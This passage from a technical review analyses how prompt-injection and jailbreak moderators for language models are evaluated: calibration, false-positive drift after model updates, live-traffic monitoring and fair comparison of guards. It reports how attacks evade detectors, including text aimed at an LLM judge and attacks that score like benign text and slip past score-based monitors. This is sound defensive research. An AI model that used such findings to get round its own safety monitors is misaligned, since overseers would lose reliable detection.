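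Calibration error is the standard measure of probability calibration. To compute it, an evaluator sorts the prompts into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of attacks in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of prompts in its bin. Biswas calculated an error of 0.907 for the larger PromptGuard 2 on the attacks alone in the harmful indirect set, although its error across all prompts in the set looks good at 0.062.

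The pooled figure is small because only 60 of the 838 documents are attacks. A moderator that scored every document 0 would never flag anything, but its pooled error would be 60/838, or 0.072. Biswas proves that *m* attacks with scores near 0 add at most *m*/N to the pooled error on N prompts, so their effect disappears as the number of benign prompts grows.

The attack-only error is 1 minus the average score, because every prompt in the calculation is an attack. It can be high even when the scores are perfectly calibrated across all documents. A moderator that scored every document at the base rate, 0.072, would have a pooled error of 0 but an attack-only error of 0.928. A moderator with a high attack-only error can also still catch most attacks. PromptGuard 2 had an error of 0.907 on the attacks but caught 78.3% of them with its threshold of 0.004. Neither error can replace TPR and FPR,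 but the attack-only error shows why an operator should not read a low score as proof of safety.

Biswas also checked whether the missed attacks worked by giving all 210 indirect injections to two small language models, which followed 41% and 43% of them. The attacks that a detector missed succeeded about as often as those it caught, with overlapping confidence intervals, so the detectors were not just missing attacks that would have failed anyway. The two larger detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the successful injections, and the smallest missed 97% or 98%.

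A judge is also vulnerable to text an attacker addresses to it, because it follows instructions. When Biswas added such text to about 210 malicious inputs, the judge's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. The same text lowered the miss rates of the two larger detectors, from 55.7% to 4.3% and from 68.1% to 18.6%, because it made the inputs look more suspicious.

### How the mix of attacks changes TPR

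Overall TPR can change a great deal even when the moderator, its threshold and its TPR on each family all stay the same. The larger PromptGuard 2 caught 99.0% of jailbreaks and 30.7% of hijack injections. If a share *w* of the attacks are jailbreaks and the rest are hijack injections, then

overall TPR = *w* × 0.990 + (1 − *w*) × 0.307.

| Jailbreaks | Hijack injections | Overall TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
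| 90% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 10% | 90% | 38% |

A test set made mostly of jailbreaks would suggest a strong detector, and one made mostly of hijack injections a weak one. The same arithmetic applies after deployment. If an application starts reading emails and web pages, more of its attacks may be indirect, and overall TPR could fall from 92% to 38% without any change in the detector. (These rates also come with false alarms on about 15% of the matching benign texts, not 1%.)

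With a different mix of the same attack families, the overall TPR could fall as low as the lowest TPR of any one family. Even that figure may be too optimistic, because fixed test sets do not measure how a moderator performs against attackers who adapt to it.

### Best thresholds by dataset

Different kinds of attack may need different thresholds if their scores fall in different ranges. Fomin calculated the threshold with the best F1 for each dataset, using probes trained without that dataset. The best threshold was 0.01 for BIPIA and for deepset, a set of direct injections, and 0.73 for jayavibhav. For all the datasets combined, the best threshold was 0.01, which gave an F1 of 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the default threshold of 0.5.

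This range overstates how far the right threshold moves, because the best-F1 threshold depends on the share of attacks in the data. In BIPIA, 95% of the prompts are attacks. Flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 0.976, so a threshold near 0 scores well even if the probe ranks the prompts badly. The probe's AUROC on BIPIA was 0.655, the lowest of the mixed datasets, so the threshold of 0.01 mainly reflects poor ranking. On jayavibhav, where half the prompts are attacks, using 0.5 instead of 0.73 lowered F1 by less than one point. The deepset result is better evidence of a misplaced threshold, because only 37% of its prompts are attacks and the default threshold lowered F1 by eight points.

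Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Reflex-Guard*. Their moderator converts a prompt into an embedding and passes it to a small classifier. At the default threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 prompts from a suffix family and all 100 encoded prompts, but none of the 60 from DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into parts.

| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
| --- | --- |
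| 0.03 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.07 or higher | 0% |

They also report that none of the 2,000 benign prompts scored above 0.027, so lowering the threshold to 0.03 caused no false alarms. On these figures, the original threshold was too high.

However, the paper contradicts itself on both parts of this result. Its text puts most DrAttack scores between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss, though the reported mean of 0.05 fits the table better. The same classifier's precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 implies that it flagged roughly one benign prompt in twenty in the main test, and lowering a threshold cannot remove false alarms. The benign prompts also all came from AlpacaEval, a source of easy prompts that also supplied the benign training data. The result shows how sharply detection of one attack family can depend on the threshold,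 but it is not good evidence that a threshold of 0.03 would produce no false alarms in use.

### Separate thresholds for separate families

Ahmed and colleagues suggest using both thresholds, 0.25 for most prompts and 0.03 for those with certain surface patterns, such as an educational or research framing. But the moderator has no label showing which family a prompt belongs to, or whether it is an attack at all. Flagging every prompt that reached any family's threshold would be equivalent to using the lowest threshold for all prompts. With a single score, family-specific thresholds therefore need a second classifier or rule to predict the family first.

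Errors in that guess affect both rates. Suppose the rule recognises 70% of the prompts in a family, and the moderator catches all of those but none of the rest. TPR for the family is then 70%. Suppose also that 5% of benign prompts trigger the rule, and that the FPR is 10% for them and 1% for the others. Overall FPR is then only 1.45% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%), but the moderator would block one in ten of the students and researchers whose prompts fit the pattern. Ahmed and colleagues note that legitimate prompts can have the same structure, but they did not measure how often their rule would flag such prompts.

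An operator could instead run a separate detector for each family and block a prompt if any of them flags it. The false alarms would add up, so twelve detectors with an FPR of 1% each could together flag up to 12% of benign prompts. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the operator could limit each detector's FPR to 1%/12, or about 0.083%. By the formula for the smallest usable threshold-setting set, certifying one such threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 3,594 benign prompts, compared with 299 for an FPR of 1%.

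An operator cannot see a prompt's attack family but can tell where the application got each text. The operator can therefore set separate thresholds for user messages, emails and tool outputs, using benign texts from each source. This would correct the judge's threshold for documents, because it was too high for both harmless and malicious ones. It would not help PIGuard on AgentDojo, where PIGuard detected only 2.1% of injections at an FPR of 1%, even with a threshold set on the benchmark's own benign outputs.

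## Keeping the false-positive rate on target when users or models change

A moderator's FPR depends only on the scores of benign prompts, so it can drift even when the attacks and the TPR stay the same. In the nine-prompt example, a threshold of 0.5 flags one of the five benign prompts. If new users instead send five benign prompts that score 0.80, 0.65, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.10, the same threshold flags three of them. The FPR rises from 20% to 60%, while the TPR stays at 3/4.

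New users change the scores on benign prompts by sending different prompts. A new version of the underlying language model can change these scores even if the prompts stay the same. Probes are especially vulnerable to this because they read the model's activations, and the developer may replace the model at any time.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold on curated instructions and then applies it to real users. They set each detector's threshold on 200 Dolly prompts for an FPR of 5% and froze it. On other Dolly prompts, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%. On 500 prompts from ToxicChat, the realised FPRs were much higher:

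| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

All but one of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded a 5% false-positive rate, and the same was true on WildChat. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged hardly anything. At that threshold, it caught only 3.7% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families.

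A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so chance could explain some of the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts came from the same population, the realised FPR would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. Sixteen of the 20 results in the table are above 9%, and most pairs still exceeded the limit after a correction for multiple tests. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly set, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the gap came from the kind of prompt rather than the number of prompts.

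Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set on them is too low. MTK and the linear probe may score Dolly prompts lower partly because they use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the perplexity filter uses no reference prompts and its FPR still rose to between 12% and 17%.

A threshold that is too low also makes detection look better than it is. On Llama-2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat threshold. An evaluator who measured false positives only on Dolly would have reported 96.5% detection at an FPR of about 5%, although the same threshold gave an FPR of 23.6% on ToxicChat.

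Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. The best prompts for setting a threshold are therefore recent ones from the operator's own service. Even these become outdated if the mix of users changes. If MTK on Vicuna had an FPR of 5% on a service's existing prompts and 25.2% on prompts from a new group of users, the overall FPR would reach 11% once the new group sent 30% of the benign traffic.

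### Replacing the language model under a probe

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim kept the prompts fixed and changed the model. They trained a linear probe on one public version of a language model, set its threshold for an FPR of 1%, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. They counted a test as damaged if the FPR at least doubled, in which case the probe "fails closed" and blocks more harmless prompts, or if it fell to half or less, in which case the probe "fails open" and becomes more permissive.

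The study has 18 main tests in two phases. The first phase covers seven updates, two of them tested on two datasets. Six of the seven turn a base model, which only continues text, into a model that follows instructions. The second phase covers nine updates, mostly to models that already follow instructions. Each result is an average over five training runs of the probe and 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts into a threshold-setting set and a test set. These are ten of the 18 results:

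| Phase | Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before / after | AUROC before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mistral-7B, base to instruct (Aegis 2.0 prompts) | 17.4 | 39.6% / 79.1% | 0.9170 / 0.9112 |
| 1 | Mistral-7B, base to instruct (WildGuardMix prompts) | 9.5 | 71.3% / 89.4% | 0.9704 / 0.9665 |
| 1 | Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% / 68.1% | 0.9199 / 0.9213 |
| 1 | Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% / 57.0% | 0.9163 / 0.9161 |
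| 1 | OLMo-2-7B, base to instruct | 3.1 | 38.0% / 57.0% | 0.9168 / 0.9211 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% / 42.7% | 0.9093 / 0.9133 |
| 2 | OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% / 89.8% | 0.9730 / 0.9760 |
| 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77.3% / 83.9% | 0.9814 / 0.9808 |
| 2 | Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73.2% / 74.1% | 0.9777 / 0.9767 |
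| 2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% / 36.5% | 0.9776 / 0.9733 |

The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, in the first row. (The ratio of 17.4 is higher than 15.12/1.01 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions.) AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests, so an operator who monitored only AUROC would have missed these rises.

In the first phase, eight of the nine tests failed closed. In the second, two failed closed, one failed open, and six stayed near the target, with FPRs between 0.78 and 1.17 times the old value. The test that failed open was the one in which Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from v0.1 to v0.2. Its FPR dropped to about a twentieth of the old value, and detection halved. One case is too few to estimate how often updates cause a moderator to fail open.

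TPR rose in all ten tests that failed closed. An operator who re-tested with only attack prompts after the Mistral base-to-instruct update would have seen TPR double, and might have accepted the new version without noticing the false alarms.

The contrast between the phases suggests that moving from a base model to an instruction-following one is the most disruptive step, but the study cannot establish this because the phases also differed in other ways. Models in the first phase received raw prompts, while the instruction-following models in the second received them inside their chat templates, the standard text that developers wrap around a user's message. The datasets also differed, and only the second phase had a selection rule fixed in advance. Shire and Kim cite concurrent work on two other model families that also found smaller drifts when the model being updated had already been through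 post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant.

The direction of the drift also depends on how the probe reads the prompt. For their main second-phase results, Shire and Kim averaged the activations over the user's message. When they read only the last position of the template, three of the nine updates failed open and none failed closed. They also reselected each probe's layer for this comparison, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

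The FPR can rise on hard-benign prompts, which are harmless but sound dangerous, even when the overall FPR stays on target. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini barely changed the FPR on WildGuardMix, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from XSTest, a set of 250 hard-benign prompts. After the Mistral base-to-instruct update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of the XSTest prompts, up from 5.3%. Operators therefore need to re-measure the FPR on hard-benign prompts separately.

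Fine-tuning by the operator can have the same effect, and safety training may be worse than general training. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 training steps, the FPR at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with the general data and 21 times with the safety data. They suggest that safety training shifts harmless prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful. They ran each kind of training only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

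### How the benign scores move

Most of these changes follow from two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the benign scores. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. A threshold T of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%. After an update that changes the benign mean to μ and the standard deviation to σ, the FPR becomes

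1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is again the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In each row below, the update changes every score, benign or attack, by the same rule.

| Change to every score | Benign mean, standard deviation | FPR | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0, 1 | 1.0% | 57% |
| Add 0.5 | 0.5, 1 | 3.4% | 75% |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 0, 1.2 | 2.6% | 71% |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 0.5, 1.2 | 6.4% | 84% |
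| Multiply by 0.9, then subtract 0.5 | −0.5, 0.9 | 0.08% | 26% |

AUROC is 0.96 in every row because none of the changes reorders the scores. The fourth row has more detections and many more false alarms, like the tests that failed closed. The last row resembles the test that failed open.

With a looser target, the same update raises the FPR by a smaller factor. If the threshold were set for an FPR of 5%, the update in the fourth row would raise the FPR to 17%, which is 3.4 times the target, compared with 6.4 times for a 1% target. When Shire and Kim repeated their 18 tests with a 5% target, only five failed closed. But the absolute increase is larger, so a looser target isn't safer. Going from 5% to 17% blocks 12 more harmless prompts in every 100, while going from 1% to 6.4% blocks about five more.

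To test the explanation on real scores, Shire and Kim took each benign score from before the update and moved it to the new mean and standard deviation:

new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ the new ones. They then compared the FPR of these constructed scores with the FPR actually measured. In the second phase they did this at seven layers for each of the nine updates. The constructed change in FPR was within a factor of 1.5 of the real one in 90.5% of the 63 comparisons, against 73.0% when they moved only the mean.

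Many of those 63 comparisons were easy because the FPR hardly changed. Among the 22 where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-number model was close enough in 17, and shifting the mean alone was close enough in nine. The model needs the mean and standard deviation from after the update, so it can explain a change in FPR only after it has happened.

### Re-scoring stored prompts and re-setting the threshold

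An operator can check for this kind of drift without labelling any new prompts.

1. Keep the benign prompts used to set the threshold, together with their old scores. The scores alone are not enough, because the new model has to process the text.
2. Run the stored prompts through the updated model and score them with the existing probe.
3. Estimate the new FPR at the old threshold.
4. If it has moved too far, set a new threshold at the budgeted quantile of the new scores.
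5. Measure the realised FPR on other benign prompts, and TPR on labelled attacks.

For the third step, the operator can simply count the stored prompts that now reach the threshold. Shire and Kim also propose an estimated-rate check, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the stored prompts' scores. It calculates the ratio

[1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)]

and raises an alarm if this is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the fourth row of the example, the ratio is 6.4%/1.0%, or 6.4, so the check would raise an alarm.

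They compared these checks with one based on AUROC, which raises an alarm if AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70. The comparison covered 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. About 103 of these were damaged, though the number depended on how they divided the prompts.

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
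| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC check failed because the updates had barely changed the ranking. With 1,000 stored prompts, the other two checks performed about equally well, so the operator gains little from the normal approximation. With only 200, the estimated-rate check separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did, probably because a 1% budget then leaves two prompts above the threshold. Neither check is fully reliable. On the Qwen2.5 update, the estimated-rate check missed about two-thirds of the few damaged layers.

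Setting the threshold again on the stored prompts returned the FPR to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase tests. These figures are averages over many splits of the data. With a single threshold set on 1,000 prompts, the FPR still has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points around a 1% target.

The new threshold restores the FPR but not always the old TPR. In the Mistral base-to-instruct test on Aegis, TPR was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the new one. The gain with the old threshold therefore came from allowing more false alarms, and at an FPR of 1% the updated model detected slightly less than the old one. In seven of the nine tests, TPR with the new threshold stayed close to its old level or exceeded it.

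The stored prompts must also resemble current traffic, or the operator will restore the FPR on the wrong population, as with the Dolly thresholds. Because the new threshold depends entirely on these prompts, the operator must protect them from tampering.

### Repairs without stored prompts

An operator who has kept no benign prompts could instead adjust the threshold so that the moderator flags the same share of live traffic as before. This works while the share of attacks stays constant. If attacks become more common, they take up more of the fixed share of flags, so the threshold has to rise and the moderator becomes more permissive as attacks increase. When Shire and Kim increased the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and TPR on Aegis fell to between 20.5% and 22.9%.

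Another approach is to convert the new model's activations into the form the old probe was trained on. Shire and Kim fitted such conversions on stored prompts and kept the old threshold. AUROC remained high, but in the first phase the FPR was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests with one type of conversion and in six with the other. After converting the activations, the operator would still have to measure the FPR and probably reset the threshold.

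### Monitoring live scores

Re-scoring stored prompts detects changes in the model but cannot detect a change in the users, because the stored prompts stay the same. For that, an operator has to watch the scores of live traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

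D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|.

Here F_recent(x) is the share of the latest 100 or 200 scores that are at most x, and F_reference(x) is the same share for a fixed reference sample. If 90% of the reference scores are at most 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.30. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit chosen from simulated streams of benign prompts. This alarm is about the traffic as a whole, unlike the moderator's flag on a single prompt.

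Leong ran 800 tests with four moderators, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random seeds. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as public jailbreaks or paraphrased harmful requests. A detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. The monitor met this standard in 86.8% of tests. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

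The monitor never missed a shift. Its failures were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the matching harmless stream. But the shifts were large and abrupt, with traffic changing from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. Attacks on a real service would usually be mixed with ordinary prompts. In a simulation with one moderator, DeBERTa, the monitor detected 80% of cases only when shifted prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic.

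An alarm means only that the scores look different, which may have nothing to do with attacks. In one of the five shifts, Leong placed harmful passages inside long harmless texts, but the software cut each text to 1,000 characters. For two-thirds of these texts, the moderators received only the harmless part, yet the monitor raised alarms in most tests.

Ordinary variety among users can also set off the monitor. Leong built a benign stream from general instructions, conversations, code and creative writing. With a limit chosen on a single source, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Choosing the limit again on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Leong ran this test only with DeBERTa, and first removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5. This excluded 62% of the creative-writing prompts, so DeBERTa's own false-positive rate on creative writing may be a bigger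 problem than the monitor's false alarms.

The same sensitivity makes the KS test a poor substitute for estimating the FPR after a model update. When Shire and Kim applied it to the stored benign prompts, it flagged 96.6% of the damaged cases but passed only 54.3% of the undamaged ones. The test reacts to large changes in the low benign scores even when no prompt crosses the threshold and the moderator's decisions stay the same.

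For slower changes, Leong also tried CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time. In simulation, it detected shifted prompts that made up 4% of traffic after about 930 prompts. On the mixed benign stream, its false-alarm rate was near 100% in one run and 6.6% in another. Leong did not find out why and makes no claim about CUSUM's reliability.

### Conformal adaptation after an alarm

Some systems are designed to adapt automatically when a monitor raises an alarm. Leong tested conformal adaptation, which replaces the moderator's single verdict with a set of plausible labels. The set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither, and the moderator abstains unless the set contains exactly one label. Coverage is the share of prompts whose set includes the true label, and the target is 90%.

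The basic method calculates 1 minus the probability the moderator gave the true label for each prompt in a labelled set, and takes roughly the 90th percentile of these values as a limit. For a new prompt, the prediction set includes every label whose value is within the limit. This set contains the true label about 90% of the time only if new prompts resemble the labelled ones. After a shift, a weighted version gives more weight to the labelled prompts most similar to the new traffic. The weights come from a second classifier trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. Leong's version keeps each weight between 0.1 and 10.

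The weighting failed for three of the four moderators. On paraphrased harmful prompts, coverage was as follows:

| Moderator | Before the shift | After, unweighted | After, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% |

For the last three, the second classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. It scored every old prompt as unlike the new traffic, so all of them received the minimum weight of 0.1, and weighting them equally had almost no effect on the method. This failure is easy to overlook because the effective sample size, which is commonly used to check whether a few prompts dominate the weights, was at its maximum of 300.

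With few prompts and long embeddings, a classifier can often separate any two samples. Leong therefore compressed the embeddings to 32 numbers before calculating the weights. On public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights became equal again. Leong did not measure the improvement in coverage on other shifts.

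High coverage would not necessarily make the moderator useful. A moderator that abstained on every prompt by returning both labels would have 100% coverage, because one of the two is always correct. Leong did not measure how often the adapted moderators abstained. The labelled prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a more extreme change than the method's theory allows for. The results show that the weighting can fail unnoticed, but they are weak evidence that the compressed version would work in practice.

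### What unlabelled scores cannot reveal

The share of traffic that a moderator flags is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, where π is the share of attacks. An operator who sees only this total cannot work out the TPR. With an FPR of 1%, a service would flag 1.5% of its traffic if 1% of prompts were attacks and the moderator caught 51% of them, or if 10% were attacks and it caught 6%.

Monitoring the full distribution of scores helps only if missed attacks score differently from harmless prompts, and often they don't. Leong tested the monitor on 22 attacks that DeBERTa had already missed, most of which scored about 0.01, like ordinary harmless text. The monitor failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs. All 40 runs used the same 22 attacks, so this doesn't give a general miss rate, but it shows that an attack missed by a moderator can also go undetected by a monitor that uses only that moderator's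 scores.

A second moderator can expose some of these attacks. In another test, Leong took 49 attacks that DeBERTa had scored as safe and flagged those where Llama Guard's score differed from DeBERTa's by more than it usually did on clean prompts. This caught 37 of the 49.

Checks on benign prompts can miss the same problem. Shire and Kim trained model updates to weaken the probe on a single category of harm. For one of the three categories, detection fell by at least ten percentage points in three of five training runs, but neither the AUROC check nor the estimated-rate check flagged the drop. Re-scoring a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught it in all three runs. They designed this check after seeing the results, and it covers only the categories for which the operator has kept labelled attacks.

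## Comparing two or more moderators

A moderator can always catch more attacks by flagging more prompts. When two moderators run at their default settings, a gap in TPR may therefore come from better ranking, a lower threshold or both. Fomin compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with two released guard models and a judge, on the benchmark of about 105,000 prompts described earlier. Each dataset was left out of the probe's training before the probe was tested on it. These are the detection rates at default settings:

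| | Probe | PromptGuard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 69.7% | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 71.2% | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% |
| Indirect injections | 66.7% | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% |
| Password extraction | 79.2% | 100% | 15.2% | 31.8% |
| FPR on benign prompts | 6.8% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |

The probe flags a larger share of jailbreaks than PromptGuard 2, by 23 percentage points, but it also flags 17 times as many benign prompts. The table therefore does not show which of the two is better at ranking jailbreaks above benign prompts.

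### Matching the false-positive rate

A fair comparison gives every moderator the same false-positive budget.

1. Fix the budget, for example 1%, before looking at any results on attacks.
2. Set each moderator's threshold to that budget on the same benign prompts.
3. Measure each realised FPR on a second set of benign prompts, again the same for all.
4. Compare TPR family by family, with a paired interval for each difference.

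The evaluator should calculate the rates by counting flagged prompts. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examined software that instead estimated them by linear interpolation between the thresholds listed for a ROC curve. For one classifier, the software reported an FPR of 50.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Counting gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 benign items, or 1.5%.

Pairing matters because two moderators usually agree on most attacks. Suppose that out of 500 attacks, moderator A catches 60 that B misses, and B catches 35 that A misses. A leads by 25 attacks, or 5 percentage points. Only the 95 disagreements contribute to the uncertainty, so the 95% margin of error is about 3.8 points. If the two TPRs were near 60% and 55%, treating them as independent would give a margin of about 6 points, and the lead would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

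That calculation holds the thresholds fixed. To include their uncertainty, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap and reset both thresholds in every repetition. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) similarly refits the threshold in each of 1,000 draws.

### The probe and the released guards at equal rates

Fomin also moved the probe's threshold to match the FPR of each of the other three moderators.

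| FPR | Moderator | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password extraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | PromptGuard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% |
| 0.4% | Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| 3.0% | Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| 3.0% | Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| 4.4% | Judge | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| 4.4% | Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

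On jailbreaks, the probe goes from 23 points ahead of PromptGuard 2 to 28 points behind. Its lead over Llama Guard shrinks from 42 points to 27. Fomin claims in the introduction that at matched FPR, probes lead all three on indirect injections and on attacks against agents. But PromptGuard 2 beats the probe on indirect injections in Fomin's figures, and Fomin could not test it on the agent attacks because it does not accept tool descriptions.

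The matched threshold depends on which benign prompts are used. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails but only 0.4% of the Dolly prompts. Leaving out Enron would lower its overall FPR from 6.8% to 3.4%, so an operator whose users never submit emails could get a quite different matched threshold.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.9, Fomin reports an FPR of 3.7% and detection of 53.1% of indirect injections, yet the matched comparison gives 60.4% at the stricter FPR of 3.0%. Raising one threshold on the same scores cannot increase detection, so the prompts, the probes or how the threshold was applied must have differed. The extraction figures have the same problem, but the jailbreak figures are consistent, rising steadily with FPR.

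Fomin moved only the probe's threshold, never those of the guards. PromptGuard 2 wins on jailbreaks at 0.4%, but it might not at 3%.

### When ROC curves cross

Which of two moderators is better can depend on the budget. Suppose moderator A is the one from the nine-prompt example. Moderator B scores the same four attacks at 0.90, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45, and the same five benign prompts at 0.75, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

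| False-positive budget | Best TPR, A | Best TPR, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 20% | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| 40% | 4/4 | 4/4 |

Moderators A and B both have an AUROC of 0.85, and at a threshold of 0.5 each catches three attacks and flags one benign prompt. But A catches twice as many attacks as B when the operator allows no false alarms, and B catches more when the operator allows a false-alarm rate of up to 20%, where the two curves cross.

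In the Llama-3 results of Tehabsim and colleagues described earlier, the linear probe had the higher mean TPR at a budget of 1%, but MTK had the higher mean TPR at 5%. The ranking also reversed on Mistral, where the probe led by 28.6% to 16.0% at 1% and MTK led by 60.8% to 50.6% at 5%.

The Llama-3 reversal is the more convincing of the two. At the 5% budget, the actual FPRs on Llama-3 were close (3.0% for the probe and 3.2% for MTK). On Mistral they were 2.8% and 4.8%, so part of MTK's lead there may come from its higher FPR. The suffix family SAA also accounts for over two-fifths of that lead, because MTK caught all the SAA attacks and the probe caught 46.6%.

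Small samples can make ROC curves appear to cross by chance. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that two detectors have swapped ranks between test conditions only if one detector's lead in the original condition and the other's lead in the new condition are both distinguishable from zero after a correction for multiple tests. The same rule would work for comparing detectors at two false-positive rates.

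Two moderators with similar AUROCs can still differ greatly at the operator's false-positive budget, even if their ROC curves don't cross. Mishra and colleagues tested detectors on harmful and benign requests that they or earlier researchers had reworded. A linear probe and Llama Guard 3 both had an AUROC of 0.81. At an FPR of about 4.5%, the probe caught 31.5% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 39.5% (medians over 15 language models).

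### Moderators that return only a verdict

A judge that returns only verdicts has a single operating point, which depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four prompts and tested each on the same 10,054 indirect injections and benign texts.

| Moderator | TPR, indirect injections | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge, basic instructions | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Judge, instructions that name indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
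| Judge, three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Probe, threshold of 0.5 | 68.2% | 3.4% |

Instructions that named the attack did better on both rates than the basic instructions. The security-analyst version caught the most attacks but flagged 40.6% of the harmless OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of the benign BIPIA emails. An evaluator who ran all four versions and reported only the best would be tuning on the test data, just as if they had picked a threshold by its test results.

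FPRs measured on different benign sets are not comparable. For example, the judge with basic instructions had an FPR of 1.4% in this test and 4.4% on the full benchmark. A judge can be thresholded smoothly if its token probabilities are used as scores, as in Biswas. Fomin's claim that it cannot be is true only of written verdicts.

If no such score is available, the evaluator can move the scored moderator to the judge's operating point.

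1. Count the benign prompts that the judge flags. Call the number *k*.
2. Set the scored moderator's threshold at its *k*-th highest score on the same benign prompts.
3. Compare the two TPRs on the same attacks.

If tied scores make it impossible to flag exactly *k* benign prompts, the evaluator can report the TPRs at the nearest thresholds on either side. In Fomin's test, the probe's FPR at its default threshold was already slightly below that of the judge with three examples, and its TPR was 22 points higher.

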